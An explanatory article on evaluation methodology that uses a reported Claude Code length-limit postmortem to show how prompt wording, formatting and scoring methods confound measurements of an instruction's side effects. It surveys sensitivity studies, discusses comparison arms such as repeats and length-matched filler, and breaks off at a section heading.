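# Prompt Wording as a Confound When Measuring the Side Effects of an Added Instruction

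## What an added instruction's side effect is, and how wording gets mixed into it

People who build products on large language models steer them largely by adding instructions to the prompt, the text that the model responds to. An added instruction can also change behaviour that it doesn't mention. For example, a request for short answers may lower accuracy on mathematics. Such a change is a side effect of the instruction. A simple way to measure a side effect is to run the same test with and without the instruction and compare the scores. But models are also sensitive to wording, so the comparison mixes the effect of the instruction's content with the effect of its phrasing.

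### The Claude Code length limit

Claude Code is a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, a program in which a model reads files, runs commands and edits code for a user. Every session starts with a system prompt, standing text that the developer writes and places before anything the user types. In the spring of 2026, users complained for weeks that Claude Code had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a postmortem of April 23, 2026, traced the complaints to three changes. One lowered the default for how much the model reasons, another introduced a bug that kept deleting its earlier reasoning, and the third added an instruction to the system prompt.

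Before releasing Claude Opus 4.7, which tends to write at length, Anthropic added two sentences under the label "Length limits" to make its output shorter. The first was to "keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words" (a tool call is a step in which the model runs a command or opens a file). The second capped final responses at 100 words unless the task required more detail. Scores did not fall in several weeks of internal testing, and the instruction shipped with Opus 4.7 on April 16. During a later investigation, engineers ran ablations, removing lines from the system prompt to see what each one did, on a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the company withdrew the instruction on April 20.

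Anthropic blamed the instruction "in combination with other prompt changes", without listing them. It reported no margin of error and no test of any other wording.

### The deployment question and the content question

Anthropic had to decide whether to keep those two sentences in that system prompt. This is a deployment question about what that exact text does in that exact prompt. Removing the text and rerunning the tests answers it, within the limits of noise. Whether the request for brevity, the figure 25 or the ≤ sign caused the damage doesn't matter for that decision, because removing the text removes all three.

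Someone who maintains a different coding agent will instead read the postmortem to learn whether asking a model to be brief makes it worse at programming. This is the content question, and the request it concerns can take many forms. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, shows how much those forms vary. One version of Mistral Vibe's system prompt opened with "CRITICAL: Users complain you are too verbose". The Hermes prompt has a milder line about putting usefulness ahead of verbosity, and the OpenHands base prompt doesn't mention length, though its add-ons for some models do. None of these developers can infer the effect of their own wording from Anthropic's 3%.

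Studies disagree on whether asking for brevity raises or lowers accuracy. In *Ensuring Reproducibility in Generative AI Systems for General Use Cases* (2025), the system prompt "Please write as concisely as possible." lowered correctness by 1.7 percentage points on average. In *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, Hakim (2026) limited answers to under 50 words on mathematical problems and under 10 on reading comprehension, and the accuracy of large models rose by 26 points. However, Hakim tested these limits on only 115 of the 1,485 problems, chosen because large models had done worse on them than small ones, which left unusual room for any change of prompt to help. The two studies also used different models and tasks, so the difference between their results does not measure the effect of wording.

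Comparing many wordings helps show whether a side effect comes from an instruction's content or its wording. *How Well do LLMs Compress Their Own Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) compared 31 prompts on a set of mathematics questions, and almost all of them fell on a single curve relating the length of the model's reasoning to its accuracy. On that task, accuracy seems to have depended mainly on how short the reasoning became, and little on which phrase shortened it. *CRISP* (2026) ran a similar check for training. It trained models to imitate their own behaviour under several conciseness instructions, and each instruction shortened the reasoning while accuracy held up. The effect of wording therefore doesn't always outweigh that of content, but an experimenter can only find that out by trying more than one wording.

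### Scores, noise and paired differences

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a rule for marking the answers, and its score is usually the share of items the model gets right. The difference between two such shares is measured in percentage points. A fall from 80% to 77% is 3 points, whereas a relative drop of 3% from 80% would end at 77.6%. Anthropic did not specify which it meant.

Scores also move when nobody has changed anything. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, distinguishes two sources of this sampling noise. Prediction noise arises because a model gives different answers to the same question on different runs. Data noise arises because the benchmark is one draw from all the equally good questions that its makers might have picked. The standard error expresses the typical size of the noise in a score. For a score *s* on *n* independent items, each marked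 right or wrong, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives

SE = √( *s*(1 − *s*) / *n* )

and a range of 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score makes the usual 95% confidence interval. HumanEval, a coding benchmark, has 164 problems, so a model that solves half of them has a standard error of about 4 points. With fewer than a few hundred items the usual intervals tend to be too narrow, as Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, warn.

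An experiment on an added instruction has at least two arms, or prompt conditions. One arm uses the base prompt, which is everything except the added instruction, and another uses the base prompt with the instruction included. Both arms run on the same items, so the experimenter can subtract the scores item by item and average the results to get the paired difference. Wang compares this to an exam, where a gap between two candidates means more if both sat the same paper, because neither can have had easier questions.

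An invented example shows how much pairing helps. Suppose a model answers 400 of 500 items correctly under the base prompt and 385 with the instruction added, a fall of 3 points. Treating the two sets of answers as unrelated gives a standard error of 2.6 points and an interval from −8.1 to +2.1, which includes zero. Suppose also that 25 answers went from right to wrong, 10 went from wrong to right and the other 465 were marked the same both times. The standard error of the paired difference is the standard deviation of the item-by-item differences divided by √*n*, which is 1.2 points here. The interval now runs from −5.3 to −0.7, so chance is a poor explanation for the fall.

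Nobody outside Anthropic can do this calculation for the 3% drop, because the postmortem doesn't give the number of items or runs. It also doesn't give the number of evaluations in the broader set, and one bad result out of thirty would be much less surprising than one out of two. The matching drop in two models makes chance a less likely explanation, but it doesn't show whether other wording would have had the same effect, since both models received the same two sentences. A bigger benchmark would measure the effect of those sentences more precisely and leave the effect of any other request for brevity as uncertain as before.

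### Every edit is a compound treatment

In causal inference, the added instruction is called a treatment, like the drug in a clinical trial. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) argue in *Compared to What?* that every textual edit is a compound treatment, because the variable of interest always comes with the text that carries it. In the Claude Code case, the variable is brevity, and it comes with the length of the two sentences, their place in the prompt, the label with its colon, and the choice of "≤" over "at most". Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026) found in *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* that naive estimates of the effects of text are significantly biased for this kind of reason.

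Attributing the drop to brevity assumes that the carrier does not matter, so that any other way of making the same request would have given the same result. This assumption is called treatment variation irrelevance. *Causal Inference Under Multiple Versions of Treatment* (VanderWeele and Hernán, 2013) also calls it the "no-multiple-versions-of-treatment assumption".

Schwartz, Gatto and Campbell (2012), in *Extending the sufficient component cause model*, imagine a trial that assigns people to cycle 30 miles a week and counts how many lose weight. Unknown to the researcher, some of the rides cross hills and others are flat. Some people would lose weight only on the hills, where they have to work hard, and others only on the flat, where they ride faster. The effect of cycling therefore has no single value, because it depends on the mix of routes and on how many people respond differently to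 the two. The same problem arises in a prompt experiment, where test items take the place of riders and wordings take the place of routes. An experiment with a single wording is in a slightly worse position than the trial, because it measures the effect of that one wording and reports it as the effect of the instruction.

Language models can respond differently to instructions that demand the same thing. Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, used four versions of an instruction to ask nine models for answers of an exact number of words, which a program then counted. The models complied 54.9% of the time with a short, direct instruction, 48.2% with a longer sentence, 36.7% when the number came later in the sentence, and 33.8% when the instruction told the model to avoid any other number. If a brevity request behaves similarly, some versions will shorten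 the answers more than others, and any effect of shortening on accuracy will vary too.

Judea Pearl would put the problem differently. *On the Consistency Rule in Causal Inference* objects to treating the consistency rule as an assumption. The rule links the outcome that someone would have had under a treatment to the outcome that researchers observe when the person receives it. Pearl holds that it is a theorem of the logic of counterfactuals and needs no alteration even where different versions of a treatment have side effects. This disagreement makes little difference to someone testing prompts. Yang and colleagues grant that the edit itself is definite, since anyone can list the tokens (the word fragments that a model reads) that changed. The effect of "brevity", however, has no definite meaning. One version is therefore enough to define the deployment question, but the content question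 has no exact answer until someone decides which versions count as the same request.

It can be hard to tell a change of wording from a change in what an instruction asks. InfoQ's news report on the postmortem, *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*, printed the two limits in quotation marks as "25 words or less" and "100 words or less". Replacing the original symbol with "or less" is a change of wording. The report also left out the exception for tasks that require more detail, which changes what the instruction asks, though few human readers would notice. Schwartz and colleagues point out that, in general, the more narrowly researchers define a treatment, the less its versions can differ and the less researchers learn from the result about anything else. For example, "a 25-word cap on text between tool calls" is easier to define precisely than "brevity", but fewer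 people need to know its effect.

Yang and colleagues draw on VanderWeele and Hernán for some ways to handle multiple versions of a treatment. A researcher can narrow the treatment's definition until the differences between versions stop mattering, vary the wording and show that the effect is stable, or settle for a meaningful average across versions. Yang and colleagues use a form of averaging that compares the effect of an edit with that of ordinary paraphrasing.

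### Splitting the observed shift

Let *D* be the observed shift, the score with the added instruction minus the score without it. For one version *v* of the instruction,

*D*ᵥ = *C* + *W*ᵥ + *e*

Here *C* is the content effect, which can be defined as the average shift over all wordings that count as the same request. *W*ᵥ is the wording effect, the amount by which this version departs from that average, and *e* is noise. Without noise, a shift of −3 points fits *C* = −3 and *W*ᵥ = 0, but it fits *C* = 0 and *W*ᵥ = −3, or *C* = −5 and *W*ᵥ = +2, equally well. The standard error describes only *e*. More items and runs shrink *e*, but only testing more versions can separate *C* from *W*ᵥ.

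The sum is convenient, but it can mislead when its parts interact. Wording may change how strongly the request acts. Putting "CRITICAL" in front of a brevity request might make a model follow it more strictly, but the word can't have that effect in front of filler, which is inserted text that asks for nothing relevant. An experimenter who measured the effect of "CRITICAL" on filler and subtracted it from *D*ᵥ would then get the wrong content effect.

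The instruction can also interact with the base prompt. In an ablation in *PRIME* (2026), a paper on algorithmic reasoning, researchers removed four components of a prompt one at a time and then all at once. For the model with 8 billion parameters, the single removals lowered the score by a total of 59.6 points and the joint removal lowered it by 59.5, so the effects were almost exactly additive. For the model with 120 billion parameters, the single removals lowered the score by 2.3, 4.6, 8.1 and 0.7 points, or 15.7 in total, while removing all four together lowered it by 38.6. Presumably the larger model could use the remaining components to make up for a missing one.

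Even the sign of an effect can depend on the surrounding text. In *Spurious Prompts* (2026), researchers built a prompt for a small model piece by piece. Two of the pieces lowered accuracy when added, but removing any single piece from the finished prompt also lowered accuracy.

Removing one line at a time, as Anthropic did, therefore measures what a line does given all the other lines. If the length limit did harm only alongside some other recent change, removing either one would have restored the score, and an ablation would have attributed the full loss to each. The phrase "in combination with other prompt changes" leaves this possibility open.

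It also ties the result to a prompt that Anthropic has since largely discarded for its newer models. In July 2026, Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reported that the company had removed over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5, "with no measurable loss" on coding evaluations. One reason was that instructions from different sources clashed within a single request, such as one asking for appropriate documentation and another forbidding comments. The evaluations may not have been sensitive enough to detect a loss, since the first tests of the length limit had shown none either. Whether a 25-word cap would hurt the newer models in their much shorter prompt is a new deployment question that can't be answered from the April figure.

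## How much scores move when only wording or format changes

Anthropic's 3% drop is hard to interpret without knowing how far scores move when a prompt's wording or layout changes but its meaning doesn't. Published figures range from less than half a point to 76 points, largely because researchers compared different prompts, tested different models and marked the answers differently.

### The 76-point and 42% differences

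Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, varied the layout of prompts without changing the words. The prompts were few-shot, meaning that they showed the model some solved examples before the question. In a format such as "Passage: … || Answer: …", each field has a label and a separator (the colon), and two bars divide the fields. They wrote a grammar, a set of rules that generates equivalent formats by changing the separators, spacing, capitalisation of the labels and numbering of the answer options. Further rules exclude unnatural layouts, such as one with a line break after every label but none between the fields.

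Running every format on every question would take too much compute, so the team built a search tool called FormatSpread. It tries formats on small batches of questions and keeps returning to the ones most likely to be the best, given the results so far. It then repeats the search for the worst format. The spread is the difference in accuracy between the best and worst formats.

The team tested Llama 2, Falcon and GPT-3.5 models on 53 multiple-choice and classification tasks. The largest spread between formats was 76 points, for the Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters. The median spread was 7.5 points with ten random formats per task. GPT-3.5 had a median spread of 6.4 points with 320 formats.

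Even the median overstates the difference an experimenter would normally see. A spread compares the best format with the worst, while an experiment on an added instruction compares two prompts that nobody picked for their scores. If scores across formats are normally distributed, the best and worst of ten are about 3.1 standard deviations apart on average. A spread of 7.5 points then implies a standard deviation of about 2.4 points, and two randomly chosen formats would differ by a little under 3 points on average. That is still about the size of the drop Anthropic reported. The spread also widens as researchers try more formats, reaching nearly 6 standard deviations with 320 formats, so GPT-3.5's scores probably varied less across formats than its median spread suggests.

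Differences of this size can reverse a comparison. Sclar and colleagues took cases in which one Llama 2 model beat another by at least 2 points under one format, then compared the same pair under a different format. For the models with 13 and 70 billion parameters, the model that had lost under the first format won by at least 2 points under the second 14% of the time. In 76% of those reversals, both the original result and the reversed one were statistically significant on 1,000 items. The significance tests didn't rule out these reversals because they account only for the choice of questions, not the choice of format. Formats that suited one model often didn't suit another.

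*Does Prompt Formatting Have Any Impact on LLM Performance?* (He, Rungta and colleagues, 2024) tested larger layout changes by giving four GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models the same content in plain text, Markdown, YAML and JSON. The paper's opening example uses the international law questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark that covers 57 subjects. One GPT-3.5 model's accuracy on these questions rose by 42% when JSON replaced Markdown, but it is unclear from the paper whether this means percentage points or a relative gain.

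On all of MMLU, the same model scored 59.4% with JSON and 50.7% with Markdown, a difference of 8.7 points. The 42% figure is for one of the 57 subjects, chosen as an illustration, and a single subject's score varies more by chance than the score on the whole benchmark. The better format also depended on the model. Both GPT-4 models scored lower on MMLU with JSON than with Markdown, one by 7.3 points.

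### Results for newer models

Larger and newer models are less sensitive to layout. In *When Punctuation Matters*, Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2025) compared methods for making models more robust, using 52 tasks, eight small open models and the kinds of format change that Sclar and colleagues introduced. They also tested GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3 on ten of the tasks. The average spread was 3.2 points for GPT-4.1 and 4.5 for DeepSeek V3, compared with 16.1 for Llama 3.1 8B and 19.0 for Qwen 2.5 7B. The standard deviations were about a third of the spreads, as the bell curve predicts, or roughly 1 point for GPT-4.1 and 1.5 for DeepSeek V3. But the spread for these large models still reached 8 to 10 points on some tasks, so an experimenter who tests an instruction on a single task can't rely on the average.

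Some of the methods helped. Putting each question to the model in several formats and taking the majority answer cut the average spread to 1.8 points for GPT-4.1 and 2.8 for DeepSeek V3. Fine-tuning, which is further training on examples, helped less. Training the small models on varied formats raised their accuracy, but only one of the eight became significantly less sensitive.

In *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?*, Choi (2026) varied the wording of an instruction but not its layout, which is closer to the problem of side effects. Choi used ten paraphrases to ask Qwen3 models of three sizes whether a passage answers a search query, then scored the resulting passage rankings from 0 to 1. The smallest model, with 1.7 billion parameters, scored from 0.20 to 0.48 depending on the paraphrase. The standard deviation across paraphrases was 0.091 for that model,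 0.033 for the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.013 for the 8-billion-parameter model.

Fine-tuning with one fixed instruction cut the standard deviation by 54% to 71% in the two smaller models. In the largest model, the standard deviation was 0.009 after Choi trained the model with a short instruction and 0.019 after training with a detailed one. These two values differed reliably from each other, but neither differed reliably from the starting value. A team that has fine-tuned a model for its task therefore can't assume that wording no longer matters.

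Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, included two commercial models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, which are older than the models in the Claude Code case. They altered the questions of six multiple-choice benchmarks in four groups of ways:

- Word-level edits add typos, delete common words, split or merge words, or insert spaces.
- Padding puts five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at each end of the text.
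- Augmentation adds a persona, an emotional phrase or an explanatory paraphrase.
- Paraphrasing rewords the question, with GPT-4o changing the vocabulary, the sentence structure or whatever it likes.

The table gives the fall in accuracy under the most harmful edit in each group, in percentage points, averaged over the six benchmarks.

| Model | Word-level edits | Padding | Augmentation | Paraphrasing |
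|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

The word-level figures are large partly because the edits are severe. By default, each word has a 50% chance of being picked for typos, which makes the text far messier than any prompt a developer would ship. Paraphrasing, the edit closest to the wording effect defined in the previous section, did little harm to most models' scores. None of the six open models lost more than 1.2 points, and Llama 3.1 8B gained up to 3.2.

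GPT-5 is the exception, with all three kinds of paraphrase lowering its score by 4.6 to 5.7 points. The estimate is imprecise, and the 95% interval for the largest fall runs from 0.7 to 12.4 points. Romanou and colleagues ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, and its score might have been steadier with more. But step-by-step reasoning made little difference to Claude Opus 4.5, whose average loss from three word-level edits was 2.8 points without it and 2.4 with it.

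GPT-5's scores under the three kinds of paraphrase lay within about 1 point of each other, but it scored noticeably higher on the original wording. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models on six benchmarks, with five paraphrases of each question, and found that most models do better on the original. On MMLU, 28 of the 34 scored lower on paraphrases. One possible reason is that models saw the original questions in training. The gap showed a weak tendency to be more common on older benchmarks, which would fit that explanation, but six benchmarks are too few to establish the trend. Memory probably doesn't explain all of GPT-5's losses, because its score also fell 4.0 points when a persona was added, which presumably leaves the question's wording unchanged.

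Romanou and colleagues treat an edit as preserving meaning if the correct answer stays the same and the question keeps the information needed to find it. Adding a persona meets this definition, but in an experiment on side effects the persona would be an added instruction with its own content. The drop in score it caused ranged from less than 0.1 points for Qwen3 8B to 14.8 for Llama 3.1 8B. The augmentation figures therefore give some idea of how much an added sentence unrelated to the task can lower scores, and shouldn't go into an estimate of the wording effect.

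A 3-point side effect would be larger than the paraphrasing loss of every model in these tests except GPT-5, but well within the differences that layout alone produces on single tasks. These studies reworded or reformatted test questions and task descriptions, but none reworded a length limit inside a long system prompt. They therefore indicate the scale of the problem but can't replace a measurement on the prompt in question.

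### Changed answers that cancel out

A score can change only slightly even when many answers change. In Lunardi and colleagues' tests, models on average gave more than one answer to 15% to 30% of questions across the original wording and its five paraphrases. Some answers went from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, which partly offset each other in the total score. Others went from one wrong option to another, which did not affect the score.

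This matters for reading the best-known claim in *Brittlebench*, that meaning-preserving edits account for up to half of the variance in a model's performance. Romanou and colleagues give each answer a value *Y*, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. They then split the variance of *Y* into two parts:

Var(*Y*) = *V*(item) + *V*(prompt)

*V*(item) is large when the model always gets some questions right and always gets others wrong. *V*(prompt) is large when the model gets the same question right under some edits and wrong under others. *V*(prompt) made up roughly half of the total for most of the open models and more than 25% for the two commercial ones.

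Prompt edits can change many individual answers with little effect on the score, as an invented example shows. Suppose a model always gets 60 of 100 questions right, always gets 20 wrong, and gets the other 20 right under half of the edits. Its accuracy is 70%, so the variance of *Y* is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Each unstable question has a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and a fifth of the questions are unstable, so *V*(prompt) is 0.05, or 24% of the variance. But if a different ten of the unstable questions come out right each time, the model scores exactly 70% under every edit.

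Romanou and colleagues also describe the prompt share as an upper bound. They ran each version of each question once, so they can't tell whether an answer changed because of the edit or would have changed on a second run anyway. *V*(prompt) therefore includes the prediction noise described in the previous section. It also depends on the choice of edits, since heavier typos would raise it. For both reasons, "half of the variance" doesn't mean that half of a measured side effect, such as a 3-point drop, is due to wording.

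Changes in individual answers make a side effect harder to measure even when they cancel out in the average. If a share *f* of *n* items changes between right and wrong, equally in both directions, the standard error of the paired difference is about √(*f*/*n*). If a fifth of 200 items change, the standard error is 3.2 percentage points. Even if the instruction had no effect on average accuracy, a test of that size would show a gain or loss of 3 points or more about a third of the time.

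### Does the instability come from the model or the scorer?

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the sensitivity reported in earlier studies comes from how answers were scored. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, with 12 prompt templates for each, and scored the answers in two ways. For multiple-choice questions, the traditional method was log-likelihood scoring, which selects the option the model assigns the highest probability instead of having it write an answer. With the alternative method, the model wrote its answer freely and an LLM judge, usually Gemini 2.0 Flash, decided whether it matched the correct one.

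On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, the variation in scores across templates depended heavily on the scoring method. Under log-likelihood scoring, Gemma 2 9B's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90%, with a standard deviation of 28 points, compared with 0.5 points when the judge was used. Using the judge also made the ranking of the four open models more stable, raising the average correlation between rankings under different templates from 0.30 to 0.92.

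This may be because the templates changed the form of the answer as well as the wording of the request, and the scorer did not account for this. One template asked for "I have chosen option" followed by the choice, another asked for "The answer is" and the choice, and several just ended with "Response:" or a similar cue. Some labelled the options with letters and others with numbers. A model that is about to write "I have chosen option" is unlikely to put much probability on a bare "B" as its next word.

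A judge could produce stable scores just by being lenient, so Hua and colleagues had three students mark a sample of the answers. The students' majority verdicts agreed closely with the judge's. On MATH, a benchmark of mathematics problems, a conventional scorer that recognises equivalent expressions gave results about as stable as the judge's, so a judge isn't the only remedy.

The same human marks show that Hua and colleagues' conclusion, that templates have minimal impact on correctness, fits easy benchmarks better than hard ones. For each benchmark, the students marked one model's answers to 50 questions under all 12 templates. On ARC-Challenge, 86% of the questions got the same verdict all 12 times. On GPQA, which has graduate-level science questions, only 52% did. The verdicts on the rest switched between right and wrong, even though people had read the answers. With 50 questions, the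 52% has a margin of error of about 14 points either way, and it describes only Gemma 2, a small model that probably guessed at many of the GPQA questions. The conclusion also fits total scores better than individual answers.

Other studies found sensitivity to wording that a mismatch in answer format can't easily explain. All ten of Choi's paraphrases asked for the same two labels, "Relevant" and "Irrelevant", yet the smallest model's score more than doubled from the worst paraphrase to the best. Lunardi and colleagues reworded only the questions and kept the request for an option number the same.

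Log-likelihood scoring can also be the more stable method. Seleznyov and colleagues found that Gemma 2 9B's standard deviation across formats averaged 1.5 points when they ranked the options by probability, and 16 points when the model wrote an answer that had to match the correct text exactly. Their prompts included two solved examples, which showed the model what an answer should look like and may have made the probabilities more reliable. A scoring method that is stable with one set of prompts can therefore be unstable with another.

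The judge model can also add instability to the scores. On ARC-Challenge, Gemini 2.0 Flash's accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.0 points when Gemini was also the judge and 0.5 points when GPT-4o mini was. For the other six models, the standard deviations were nearly the same with either judge.

Strict marking may also explain part of the *Brittlebench* results. Romanou and colleagues accepted only an answer inside a particular tag. In their separate analysis of step-by-step reasoning, they left out questions for which they couldn't extract an answer. Without step-by-step reasoning, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 92.0% on the unaltered questions in that analysis, compared with 78.6% in the main results. Three word-level edits lowered its score by an average of 2.8 points, compared with 5.1 in the main results. The two analyses also appear to weight the benchmarks differently, so failed extractions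 may explain only some of the gap.

### Side effects that the scorer creates

Added instructions are especially likely to cause this kind of error, because they often change the form of the answer. A model told to be brief may drop the phrase or tag that the scorer looks for. A model told to explain its work may reach the output limit before it gives an answer. A rigid scorer marks both as wrong, so the experiment records a parsing failure as a loss of accuracy. A larger benchmark doesn't help, because the scorer makes the same mistake on the extra items.

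The easiest check is to count the outputs in each arm in which the scorer found no answer. In the invented example from the previous section, a model got 400 of 500 items right under the base prompt and 385 with the instruction added. Suppose the scorer found no answer in 2 outputs from the base arm and 20 from the other, and marked all 22 wrong. If all 22 were actually right, the totals would be 402 and 405. Depending on what those outputs contain, the true difference could be anything from a loss of 3.4 percentage points to a gain of 1.

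Dropping the unparsed outputs can introduce a different error. If they come mostly from hard questions, dropping them from one arm makes that arm's test easier. Romanou and colleagues dropped a question from both arms if extraction failed in either. This keeps the comparison paired but limits the result to questions with readable answers in both arms.

A better fix is to rescore the saved outputs from both arms with a second method, such as an LLM judge or a more tolerant parser. In the example, suppose the judge marks as correct both unparsed outputs from the base arm and 16 of the 20 from the other arm, and all other scores stay the same. The totals become 402 and 401, and the loss shrinks from 3 points to 0.2.

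Rescoring is worthwhile even if every output parses. A scorer that takes the first capital letter will score "A careful look at the options suggests C" as A. Choi found a different discrepancy on a product-search task, where the model produced a valid label 99.8% of the time. When the model wrote its answers, the standard deviation across paraphrases rose after fine-tuning, from 1.2 points to 1.4 or 1.7 depending on the training instruction. When Choi instead compared the probabilities of the two labels, the standard deviation fell from 1.4 points to 1.2 or stayed at 1.4. These differences are tiny and Choi gives no confidence intervals, so they are weak evidence about fine-tuning. But they show that two reasonable scoring methods can give different estimates of sensitivity even when almost every output parses.

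The remaining check is to read a sample of outputs by hand. The most informative outputs are those for items whose mark changed between the arms. In the example, 35 items changed, 25 from right to wrong and 10 from wrong to right, which is few enough to read them all. Reading only the 25 would bias the result, since correcting their marks could only make the loss smaller. The sample should also include a few items whose marks didn't change, because the scorer may have made the same mistake in both arms.

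Readers shouldn't know which arm an output came from, although a very short answer may reveal it. Hua and colleagues took a similar precaution by not telling their students what the study was about. One reader may be enough for multiple-choice questions, where the students almost always agreed with each other. Two would be safer for free-form answers about stories, where the students agreed much less often, both with each other and with the judge.

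Reading the outputs is most valuable when a score falls implausibly far. In He and colleagues' tests, one GPT-4 model scored 76.2% on the HumanEval coding benchmark with a plain-text prompt and 22.0% with a JSON prompt. In *Brittlebench*, word-level edits lowered Llama 3.3 70B's score on the same benchmark from 47.6% to 1.8%. Romanou and colleagues read the outputs and found that models had copied broken words from the prompt into their code, writing "numbe r" for "number", so the programs couldn't run even though their logic was often sound.

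Whether such a failure counts as a side effect depends on what the experiment is meant to find out. A developer whose software has to run the code, or find an answer inside a tag, needs the strict score because the software cannot use output in the wrong form. Someone who wants to know whether brevity makes a model worse at mathematics needs the tolerant score. An experiment can answer both questions by reporting, for each arm, the share of outputs in the required form and the accuracy under tolerant marking.

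## Choosing the comparison prompts

Even with fair scoring, comparing prompts with and without the instruction answers only the deployment question. It cannot answer the content question, because adding the instruction also lengthens the prompt and puts an extra command in a particular place.

A coding experiment shows how badly this comparison can mislead. İşcan (2026), in *Scaffold, Not Vocabulary?*, tested a "skill", a block of instructions on how to approach a task. This one told the model to follow the philosopher Karl Popper by treating each program as a conjecture and trying hard to refute it. A model with 0.5 billion parameters had eight tries at each of 164 programming problems. It solved 34.8% of them without the skill and 56.7% with it. Most of this 22-point gain also appeared with a placebo, a text of matched length that gave general advice on good programming and left Popper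 out. With the placebo, the model solved 54.3%. With only the skill's section headings, it solved 56.7%, the same as with the full skill.

The 2.4-point gap between the skill and the placebo could easily be chance (p = 0.60, so a gap at least this large would appear about 60% of the time if the two prompts worked equally well). Because the placebo gave real advice, the experiment compares Popper's method with ordinary advice and can't show whether advice of any kind beats irrelevant text of the same length. İşcan also ran the four arms on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which solved 95.1% to 96.9% of the problems in each arm. Those scores had almost no room to rise, so the comparison could not have detected much of a benefit.

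Each kind of comparison arm helps to rule out a different explanation for a shift.

| Comparison arm | What it can rule out | What it leaves open | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact repeat of the base prompt | The model's answers just vary from run to run | Whether any added text would do the same | With random sampling switched off, it shows no variation at all |
| Length-matched filler | Extra length alone causes the shift | Whether any instruction would do the same | The filler may help, do harm or carry a meaning of its own |
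| Irrelevant instruction in the same form | Any command of that form causes the shift | Whether other wordings of the real request would do the same | The model may find a way to apply it to the task |
| Same instruction in another position | The shift occurs only in the original position | Whether other wordings would do the same | The move may change what the instruction applies to, or how well the model obeys it |
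| Instruction asking for the opposite | Any instruction on that subject has the same effect | How far each instruction moves the score from neutral | The base prompt may already ask for the opposite |

### Repeating the base prompt

An exact repeat runs the base prompt a second time on the same items, so any difference between the two runs is prediction noise. In the invented example from the first section, the instruction changed the marks of 35 of 500 answers, a flip rate of 7%. If 30 marks also change between two runs of the base prompt, noise could account for most of the 35 changes. The direction of the changes still matters, because a repeat should gain about as many right answers as it loses, whereas the instruction mostly turned right answers wrong.

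Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, repeated part of an experiment on how often models give in when a user disputes their answers. They asked one model the same 82 questions again and drew 20 new answers to each question in every arm. The three measured differences between arms each changed by less than 1 percentage point, for example from 14.1 to 13.5. Averaging 20 answers per question had evidently removed most of the prediction noise. Because the repeat used the same questions and wording, it does not show how much either affects the results.

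Some experimenters switch off random sampling to make a model's answers repeatable. Repeating the exact prompt may then produce no changes at all, which makes the model look more stable than it is. If two answers are almost equally likely, a small change to the prompt can still change which one the model gives. An experiment without random sampling therefore has even more need of comparison arms besides the exact repeat.

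### Filler with the same length

A length-matched filler adds about as many tokens as the instruction, in the same place, but contains no request. If it lowers the score as much as the instruction does, the instruction's request may have had no effect. The SustainScore study, whose published claim is one of the two examined later, used a length-matched rewording for a similar purpose.

Fillers sometimes work as intended. *FinPersona-Bench* (2026) tested whether Claude Sonnet 4.6 would keep to an assigned investor persona if the prompt repeated the persona's mandate at every step. The placebo was regulatory boilerplate of the same length in the same position. The model scored 66.5% for how well its output fitted the persona when it saw the mandate only at the start, 62.7% with the boilerplate and 87.3% with the repeated mandate. Extra text alone is therefore unlikely to explain the improvement.

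The same experiment shows that even with a good control, pooling results can hide an effect. Repeating the mandate moved the model's behaviour in opposite directions for different personas. When the researchers pooled the personas, these shifts cancelled out, and the difference between the mandate and the boilerplate was not significant (p = 0.72). For individual personas, the mandate's effect was about ten times as large as the boilerplate's.

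Other fillers can have large effects. In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026), a small Qwen model scored 59.1% on the MMLU benchmark without filler and 57.5% with neutral text padding the prompt to 4,096 tokens. With whitespace instead of neutral text, the score fell to 36.0%. Whitespace caused no such drop at 2,048 tokens, so a filler that is safe at one length may not be safe at another.

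Filler can also raise scores. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) placed meaningless strings of dots, numbers or letters between a question and the cue for the answer. DeepSeek V3's accuracy on systems of equations rose from 31.1% to as much as 61.0%, apparently because the model used the extra tokens for hidden computation. The same kinds of filler gave no gain when they came before the question. Filler therefore has to go in the same position as the instruction it replaces.

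The effect can also depend on the task. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), most types of filler ruined one model's multiplication when the prompt included ten solved examples, but none affected its performance on a separate arithmetic task. When animal words made up at least a quarter of the filler, the model wrote outputs so long that the server timed out.

These extreme cases involve strange text or thousands of tokens, and a sentence of ordinary prose will usually have a smaller effect. But an experimenter can't assume that a harmless-looking filler is neutral. Comparing the filler with the base prompt shows whether it changes the score.

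### Irrelevant instructions in the same form

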